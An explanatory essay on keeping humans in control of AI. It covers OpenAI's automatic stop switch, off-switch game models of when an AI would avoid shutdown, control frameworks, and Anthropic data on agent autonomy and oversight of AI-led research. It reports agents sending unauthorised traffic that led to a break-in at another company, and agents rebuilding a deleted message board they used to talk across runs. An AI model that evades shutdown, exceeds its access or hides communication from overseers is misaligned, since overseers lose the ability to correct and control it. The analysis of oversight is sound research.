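If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. A model therefore can't keep itself running by disabling the switch. However, an ordinary fault could also interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research. The company evidently prefers that risk to the risk of a model keeping itself running.

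People take much longer than 35 seconds. Under rules it announced in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, Control Room's 35 seconds would add only about 1% to the total. Letting a monitor pause the job without waiting for people removes most of the delay. 日本時事新聞 reports one such automatic stop, which OpenAI uses if monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet.

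OpenAI has given software part of the right to stop a model. Delegating this right is fairly safe, since people can restart a job that a monitor paused by mistake, but delegating the decision to resume would be much riskier.

It does not seem to be public who may order a halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* measures the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", and the August rules mention three teams but no particular post or person.

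### When a machine gains by letting a person stop it

Control Room is useful only if models don't find a way around it. A machine pursuing a goal usually has a reason to look for one, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) works out when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone.

In one model, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the action would be good for her. Call the action's value to her *U*, and the value of switching off 0. Acting at once yields the average of *U*. If the person knows *U* and never makes a mistake, waiting yields the average of the larger of *U* and 0, because she allows good actions and stops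 bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is better whenever the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and stopping yields 0. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *x*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *x*, which contributes 6(1 − *x*), and a bad one with probability *x*, which contributes −8*x*. Deferring to her yields 6 − 14*x* on average, which is more than stopping yields as long as *x* is below about 0.43, so even a rather poor judge is worth consulting.

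The result changes if the machine is more reliable.

| | Action is good with probability 0.6 | Action is good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Deferring to a person who errs with probability *x* | 6 − 14*x* | 9.5 − 10.5*x* |
| Deferring is best if *x* is below | 0.43 | 0.095 |

With the better machine, the person must err less than about 9.5% of the time, or her mistakes will do more harm than the machine's. Even a perfect judge raises the average only from 8.5 to 9.5, so if the time and delay of consulting her outweigh that gain, the machine should act without asking her.

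### Overseeing reliable machines

Asking a person to approve every action therefore becomes harder to justify as machines improve. But the person in the example is equally likely to err on good and bad actions. A sensible overseer of a reliable machine would intervene only when she has strong evidence, because most of the actions she sees are good and most of the damage she does comes from stopping them. Suppose she wrongly stops just 2% of the good actions, which loses 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19. Catching every bad action would gain 1, so she does more good than harm if she catches more than 19% of them.

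The size of the possible loss matters as much as the machine's reliability. If an action is good 99% of the time and a bad outcome loses 20, as before, deferring to a person is best only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. If a bad outcome loses 1,000, acting yields −0.1 on average and deferring yields 9.9 − 19.9*x*, where *x* is the person's error rate, so deferring is best whenever *x* is below about 50%. It therefore makes sense to let a reliable agent edit files without asking but still require a person's approval before it touches a power grid.

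The machine may also misjudge its own reliability. Suppose it estimates that its actions are good 95% of the time when the true figure is 60%, and that the person errs 20% of the time. The machine calculates an expected value of 7.4 for deferring and 8.5 for acting, so it acts. The true values are 3.2 for deferring and −2 for acting. A machine like this could bypass the switch even though its objective is to serve the person, which is a good reason not to rely on the machine's own calculation to keep the switch working.

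The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the machine private information and found that it sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational, because she would sometimes stop it only because she lacks that information. This describes an engineer watching an advanced model more realistically, and it makes the incentive to defer look weaker than the 2017 paper suggested.

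Keeping the right to interrupt a machine slows it down much less than making it ask permission before acting, because it can carry on until somebody objects. The difficulty is noticing in time that there is a reason to object.

### Detecting, challenging, stopping and reversing

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as four abilities: to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision that led to it, stop the system and reverse what it has done. Whoever has these abilities must also have something to lose by failing to use them. They distinguish technical control, meaning that someone can stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Control Room provides technical control. OpenAI's record on the four abilities shows how much control depends on the institution.

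Detection was the weakest point in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A 35-second switch does not help while nobody sees a reason to press it. In September OpenAI appears to have stopped the affected run on the day of the incident. That is a great improvement, but it is only one case.

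OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes it easier to object to continuing a single job. Staff who want the job to continue must show that the alarm is false, so the person who raised it does not have to persuade anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this kind of protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. It is harder to challenge a leadership decision, such as when to resume training. Someone who thought the September restart was premature would presumably have had to persuade the Safety Advisory Group or leadership, not long after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers.

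OpenAI has shown that it can stop its own work, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", but only insiders can do this. Rosenbacke and colleagues have found no AI company that has said who outside the company could stop anything. American lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

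Operators can only partly reverse what a system has done. Going back to a checkpoint does not undo a break-in at another company, and cleaning up afterwards may not remove the cause. When OpenAI deleted a message board that its agents had set up to communicate across separate runs, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that where harm is irreversible, people have control only if they can prevent it.

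They also set a standard for any company that claims such control. The company should name the person who decides, give a date and a number that others can check, and show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. OpenAI has published numbers and stopped its own training twice, but it falls short, mainly because it has not named the person who decides.

Naming a responsible person helps only if that person has authority over the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a manager who neither understands a system nor can change it is not meaningfully responsible for it. Naming people can also make them too cautious, like a surgeon who protects his record by refusing very sick patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, not by its outcome. This is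 the right test, and it would also protect someone who stopped a training run over a warning that proved false.

A more ambitious proposal is to place an independent supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund, with the power to halt three actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a contained environment. The supervisor would know less than the company's staff and would sometimes stop harmless work. But these decisions carry very large possible losses, and in the off-switch game, oversight can tolerate the most error in such cases. It would be much harder to justify requiring the supervisor's approval for routine experiments.

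A supervisor who has the power to stop a system may still not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor at an AI company would face similar pressure, since the company could lose its lead by halting a run. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that stock exchanges avoid this problem by deciding in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops. DeepMind's resignation threshold for AlphaGo worked in much the same way. Such thresholds only cover dangers that someone has thought to measure.

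### Rules for models and rights for people

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its task without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail at a task rather than work around these rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

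The main advantage of this code over the incentive in the off-switch game is that a model following it would accept a stop even when overconfident, because it would not calculate whether deferring was worthwhile. But developers can't yet be sure a model has learned a rule in the form they intended, so a company also needs a switch outside the model. The code does not determine who controls that switch.

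In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

Stopping an agent safely is difficult when it is in the middle of a task. In the off-switch game, stopping has a value of 0, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never begun. If stopping instead has a value of −5 in the first example above, the expected value falls from 6 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, even with a perfect judge. Engineers can reduce this harm by having agents work in small steps that people can undo.

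Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, resist relying on it too readily, and disregard or reverse its output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) interprets these requirements as calling for both the power to change what the system does and enough knowledge to use that power well.

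An overseer who is able to stop a system may still hesitate to do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists willingness to act among the things an overseer needs, along with authority, skill and a correct understanding of the situation. It also includes financial cost and damage to reputation among the factors that affect whether an intervention is feasible. A junior employee who has a stop button but whose manager complains about every interruption may satisfy the letter of Article 14 of the EU AI Act without providing much oversight.

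Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then it would not cover pauses like OpenAI's, because the Act generally exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market.

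## Which decisions people keep when AI agents do the work

A person who can stop an agent at any time still has to decide how much to leave to it. Much of the evidence on what people do comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that reads files, writes and runs code, and carries out other tasks on a user's computer. Anthropic has an interest in the results and used its own models for most of the measurements, but its figures are unusually detailed.

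### Planning and execution in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session's transcript and listed every meaningful decision. It labelled each one as a planning decision, such as which approach to take, or an execution decision, such as which command to run, and attributed it to the user or to Claude.

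On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In a hypothetical session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, an average user would make 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, and Claude would make the other 35. Claude therefore probably makes most of the decisions overall, while people make most of those that determine what the work is for. The percentages give every decision the same weight, so choosing to build a payment system counts no more than choosing when to write its documentation.

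A typical session had about four turns. For each prompt, Claude took around ten actions, sometimes over 100, and produced about 2,400 words of output. It took about eight actions per prompt even when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

### Expertise and success

The researchers also had Claude rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked it to check, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can be rated an expert if she tells Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and notices a case the script gets wrong.

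A session counted as a *verified success* if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
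| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This fits Jensen and Meckling's theory, because the specific knowledge that helps a user direct an agent seems to be knowledge of the problem, which Claude may lack, more than knowledge of programming, which it already has.

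The link between expertise and how much Claude does per prompt is weaker than the table suggests. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, this compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, whereas the raw figures differ by a factor of more than two for actions and more than five for output. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from experts using Claude for different work.

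The link between expertise ratings and success is partly circular. A user who catches Claude's mistakes gets a higher expertise rating, and catching mistakes also makes success more likely. A user may also seem less expert because the session is going badly for some other reason.

Claude did all the classifying, and people could not easily check it because many sessions are too long and complex to label by hand. Anthropic compared some labels with automatic records, which showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating or changing code. This is good evidence about the type of work, but not about who made each decision. The researchers couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code.

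The study excludes non-interactive use, in which Claude runs without a person in the conversation, although this is a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer decisions in those runs, so their share of decisions across all use of Claude Code is probably lower than the study suggests.

### What approval means when people accept nearly everything

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

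Many users turn off approval requests as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They had moved from approving each action towards level 6 or 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine goes ahead unless a person steps in.

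This is a sensible way to supervise work that people can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a separate sample, which included actions by its business customers' agents. However, the figures don't prove that experience made people more trusting, because those who distrusted Claude may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

Claude also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. The agent therefore influences which decisions reach the user.

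Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless, so the 97% approval rate is not proof of carelessness. To judge how careful users were, we would need to know whether they rejected the dangerous requests.

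Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

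The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the check had let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

These testers were working on projects set up for the study, and people are probably more careful with their own files. But even three times the testers' rate would be less than half that of the automated check. It is harder to tell how well the check handles commands that look ordinary and are harmful only because of something the user knows about their business, since clearly dangerous commands do not test this.

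Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. About 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups of sessions may have involved different work, but the result agrees with the experiment.

Most users therefore have formal authority over single commands but little real authority, and their approval mainly makes them responsible for the result. Approving a plan is different because people clearly read plans and change them. The 39% and the 3% are not strictly comparable, though, since rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision. This pattern matches the larger study, in which users made most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions.

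In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's engineers wrote the check's rules, which include a category of actions it is never supposed to allow, such as sending a user's secrets elsewhere. The right to approve commands has therefore passed partly from users to Anthropic, although users can turn the check off.

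Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is good advice as long as requests for review are rare, since someone who sees two a week can think about each one.

### Delegating consequential tasks

Later in August, Anthropic announced early results from three outside groups that had each studied a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford University group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations in its sample. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes this as more than half of the "actionable" conversations, so the share of all conversations may be lower.

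People brought Claude consequential work, although earlier research had suggested that they keep such work for themselves. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. People can hand over a consequential task without handing over the decision, since someone who asks Claude whether to sign a lease still has to sign it or refuse. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word.

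The Stanford researchers also found that people varied in how much of Claude's output they understood. A tenant who can't judge Claude's advice about a lease still has the formal right to decide, but Claude may in practice be making the decision.

To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each conversation, and they received only the totals. Anthropic warns that the answers are sensitive to a question's wording and that errors are hard to catch, so "more than half" is best read as a rough figure.

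### Claude's 26% of Anthropic's research

Anthropic applied similar methods to its own staff and estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. "Led" seems to mean that Claude, rather than a person, drove the work forward. People supervised the work, so the term does not mean that Claude worked alone or had the final say.

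An April project shows how much an agent can lead while people keep important decisions. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were, hypothetically, 60% and 80%, closing a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65%.

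People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They closed 97% of the real gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week.

Those two decisions mattered a great deal because the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic sells. A near-perfect score therefore did not mean the agents had solved the problem the company cared about. Somebody had to decide whether the score measured the right thing, which could not be determined from how well the agents scored.

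Outsiders can't easily check the 26%. A model that rates work by other versions of itself may overstate their contribution, or misjudge how much an engineer contributed in an unrecorded conversation. Staff surveys are no more reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, which Anthropic thought somewhat high. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

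The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had extensive access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration.

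Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It added that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

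### Reviewing more code than people can read

Before Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its software. Anthropic put the share at over 80% in May 2026, and Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that it passed 90% four months later. Each engineer contributed about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but a person or an AI system still has to check them.

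Suppose an engineer spent 10% of her time in 2024 reviewing code, and she reads no faster now. Eight times as much code would take up 80% of her time. Forty-five times as much would take four and a half engineers reviewing full time.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Claude agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring whole chains of agents instead of individual outputs.

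Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed code change before it takes effect. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, which makes it a useful addition to human review but a weak substitute for it. People seem to have written much of the code in that test. Claude may do worse at reviewing code written by Claude, because the reviewer could share the author's blind spots.

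People can sometimes check the result without reading the code. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. An engineer would have needed ten weeks to review them all at half an hour each. People could tell from the fall in errors that the fixes had worked as a group, but not whether any of them had caused a new problem elsewhere.

Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers now emphasise autonomy and judgement more and technical expertise less, and that the company hires a smaller share of junior technical staff. This suits a company whose people mostly direct AI agents and review their work. But engineers have usually learned to recognise bad code by writing a lot of it, so Anthropic may later find it harder to recruit good reviewers.

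### Two computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can work around the shortage of reviewers by using a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. They must first write the proof in the checker's formal language, which used to take years.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by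 Axiom's staff formalised a human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days.

People chose both goals, and staff directed the work. Earlier mathematicians had supplied the main ideas of the proofs. If 40 agents worked around the clock for 11 days, they put in 10,560 hours, 80 times the 132 hours a researcher would have put in at 12 hours a day. The agents, or the software coordinating them, must therefore have made most of the detailed decisions about which agent would prove what.

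In Axiom's project, the proof checker determined whether a step was valid. The project exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Specialists in an ordinary collaboration might have argued over whether a repair was sound, but here any repair the checker accepted was good enough.

People also left much of the decision about when a proof was complete to the checker. They had previously judged this wrongly for both theorems. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it contained a serious gap that he and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that mathematicians had finished the classification of finite simple groups, but one large case remained open until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof in 2004.

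A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. People can easily judge this for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line. The classification of finite simple groups is harder, because its statement has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in a definition could make the theorem true but different from the one people wanted. People also have to confirm that the agents added no extra assumptions, but software can list the assumptions for them. Reading the definitions takes far less work than reading a 15,000-page proof, so people can keep the decision about whether the statement is right and make it well.

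Few other tasks have anything like a proof checker. A test suite checks only the cases someone thought of, and no program can confirm that a research direction was worth pursuing.

### Measures of automation and oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. It focuses mainly on the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight people and their tools achieve. Automation can affect both, since agents that run more experiments create more to check, while AI monitors can help with the checking. But a company may have good monitors and not use them, because of cost or negligence.

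Six of the measures bear most directly on human decisions.

| Measure | What a company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options or analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take with and without human review | Teams must keep the list current |
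| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on reviewing its work | Privacy, and hours don't show concentration |
| Defects in AI's work | The share of AI-written code and analysis with faults, by type of human review | Companies may define faults differently |
| Tests of oversight | How often oversight systems catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | Test conditions are artificial |
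| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | AI may avoid detection |

The other measures are AI's scores on research tasks, comparisons between people, AI and mixed teams, tests for misaligned behaviour, gains in computing efficiency, staff surveys, the number and performance of researchers, how compute is divided among activities, and compute's share of research spending. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because none is reliable alone.

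The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring real authority. Chan and colleagues suggest adding it to existing approval procedures, such as the sign-off for a training run. Executives who adopted nine in ten of an AI's recommendations unchanged would be in much the same position as the users who approved 97% of Claude's requests. Companies would be reluctant to publish such answers, so the researchers suggest reporting some measures confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

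Comparing defect rates for changes that people did and did not review could mislead, because people probably review the riskiest changes. In a hypothetical case, 3% of reviewed changes might later prove faulty, compared with 1% of unreviewed ones, even if review reduced defects. A company could learn more about the effect of review by choosing at random which of its routine changes people review.

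Anthropic already publishes figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of its agents and the allocation of compute. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

### Disagreement about how far automation will go

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants agreed that AI companies already used their best models to build better ones, but expected very different results. The paper describes four possibilities.

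In an *explosion*, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, bottlenecks are overcome, and human involvement in research falls towards zero. In a *fizzle*, AI also takes over more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating, and AI's abilities level off. Under *Amdahl's law*, AI automates some tasks completely, but the remaining tasks limit the overall speed. In an *expanding pie*, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

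By Amdahl's law, from computer science, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* at 0.26, even infinitely fast AI would make research only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher, at about 2, though its range includes 1.35. The figures are compatible because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. With *p* at 0.9 and *s* at 50, research would go about 8.5 times as fast, and no value of *s* could raise that above 10.

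Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. The tools that Anthropic's employees build to monitor their agents look like the new human work that an "expanding pie" would create, but someone who expects an explosion could reply that agents will soon build those tools too. The proof projects look like rapid progress, but someone who expects a plateau could reply that a proof checker makes success unusually easy to define.

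Participants also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect the rest of the world. Some thought AI able to do this research would succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, governments would have some time to respond after research inside the companies became largely automated.

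One sign to watch is which kinds of research work AI can do. Toner and colleagues rank these in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and strategy and leadership. The top two levels consist mostly of planning decisions, and the workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for either. Clear evidence that AI could make these decisions might therefore appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest tracking how long AI takes to get from each level to the next.

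## Whether human judgement improves the result

In 1998 Garry Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess program during the games. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

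Topalov clearly gained from having a program, but the result doesn't show whether he and Kasparov improved the programs' play. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) separates the two effects. *Augmentation* is the score of the person and the AI together minus the score of the person alone. *Synergy* is their joint score minus the score of whichever does better alone. Suppose a person scores 60, a program scores 90, and they score 85 together. Augmentation is 25 and synergy is −5, so the person gains from the program's help, but the program would do better alone. If only the result matters, synergy is the measure to use when deciding whether a person should keep a decision right.

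### Two amateurs with three computers

In June 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any help they liked. Several grandmasters entered with powerful computers. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1,685 and just under 1,400. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three ordinary computers and won the final 2.5–1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong human partner. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games.

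The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer possible moves, from their own experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each analysed different lines, and when one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They also knew which kinds of position each program tended to misjudge. In the decisive game, nearly every program favoured a quiet pawn move at move 23. The winners played a queen move instead, because it made Dobrov misplace his queen before he could advance his central pawns.

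Kasparov explained the result by saying that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine but a worse process. This is plausible, but a single tournament is weak evidence for it. Preparation also helped the winners a great deal. Stephen had tested the opening of that decisive game in hundreds of computer games, and he had found a critical pawn advance in a recent correspondence game. "Weak human" is also a little misleading, because the two men's ratings measured how well they played at the board without help, and they were evidently very good at research.

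The tournament gives better evidence that people could improve a program's play at the time. Two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra entered. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that opponents stopped both in the main tournament, and that only the larger one, which had some human help, had any chance of qualifying. The advantage was not secure, though. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reports that a team "driven by the program Hydra" won the second tournament ten months later.

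### Stronger programs

By 2014 human-led teams had only a small advantage over programs playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament Nickel directed, in which 30 entrants could choose each round whether to take part in the play or leave everything to a program. After 18 of the 29 rounds, human-led teams had scored 53.5–42.5 against programs playing alone, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses.

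The human-led teams had White in 54 of these 96 games, which raised their score. They took about 65% of the points with White and 44% with Black, so with White in half the games they would have taken about 54.4%, an advantage of about 30 rating points. Evenly matched sides would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence that people added strength. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi, who ran a private program on very powerful hardware, scored evenly against the human-led teams.

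In one of Nickel's examples, a player with the black pieces missed a winning queen check because his programs rated the position as a draw. In later tests, Stockfish took about three minutes to find the win unaided. When someone entered the next few moves by hand, it took about half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that made the line work. A person who suspects a line is worth examining can direct the search there, which helps when time is limited, although this player trusted his programs and didn't do so.

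*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that a human-led team, Anson Williams and his helpers, won the event by a point. Most entrants played in human-led teams throughout, so one of these teams was likely to win whether or not human judgement helped.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to consider a move, and the international federation allows them to use chess programs. The results of its world championship finals have changed greatly.

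| Final | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner won with 12 more wins than losses |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards won with two more wins than losses |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 because a player died |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | 54% of games finished by August 2026, all draws |

Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, wrote that one of his wins came from a clerical error. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, wrote that the only decisive games in the 33rd final were those of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. Ten players drew all their other games and share the title. Tani (2026), in a report of the same title, gave the figures for the 34th final, which has 15 players and therefore 105 games.

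By August 2026, the last two finals had together produced about 183 draws and no wins on the board. If each game had even a 2% chance of producing a winner, that many games without a win would happen only about one time in 40. The unfinished games may include the more contested ones, so the true chance of a win could be somewhat higher than these results suggest.

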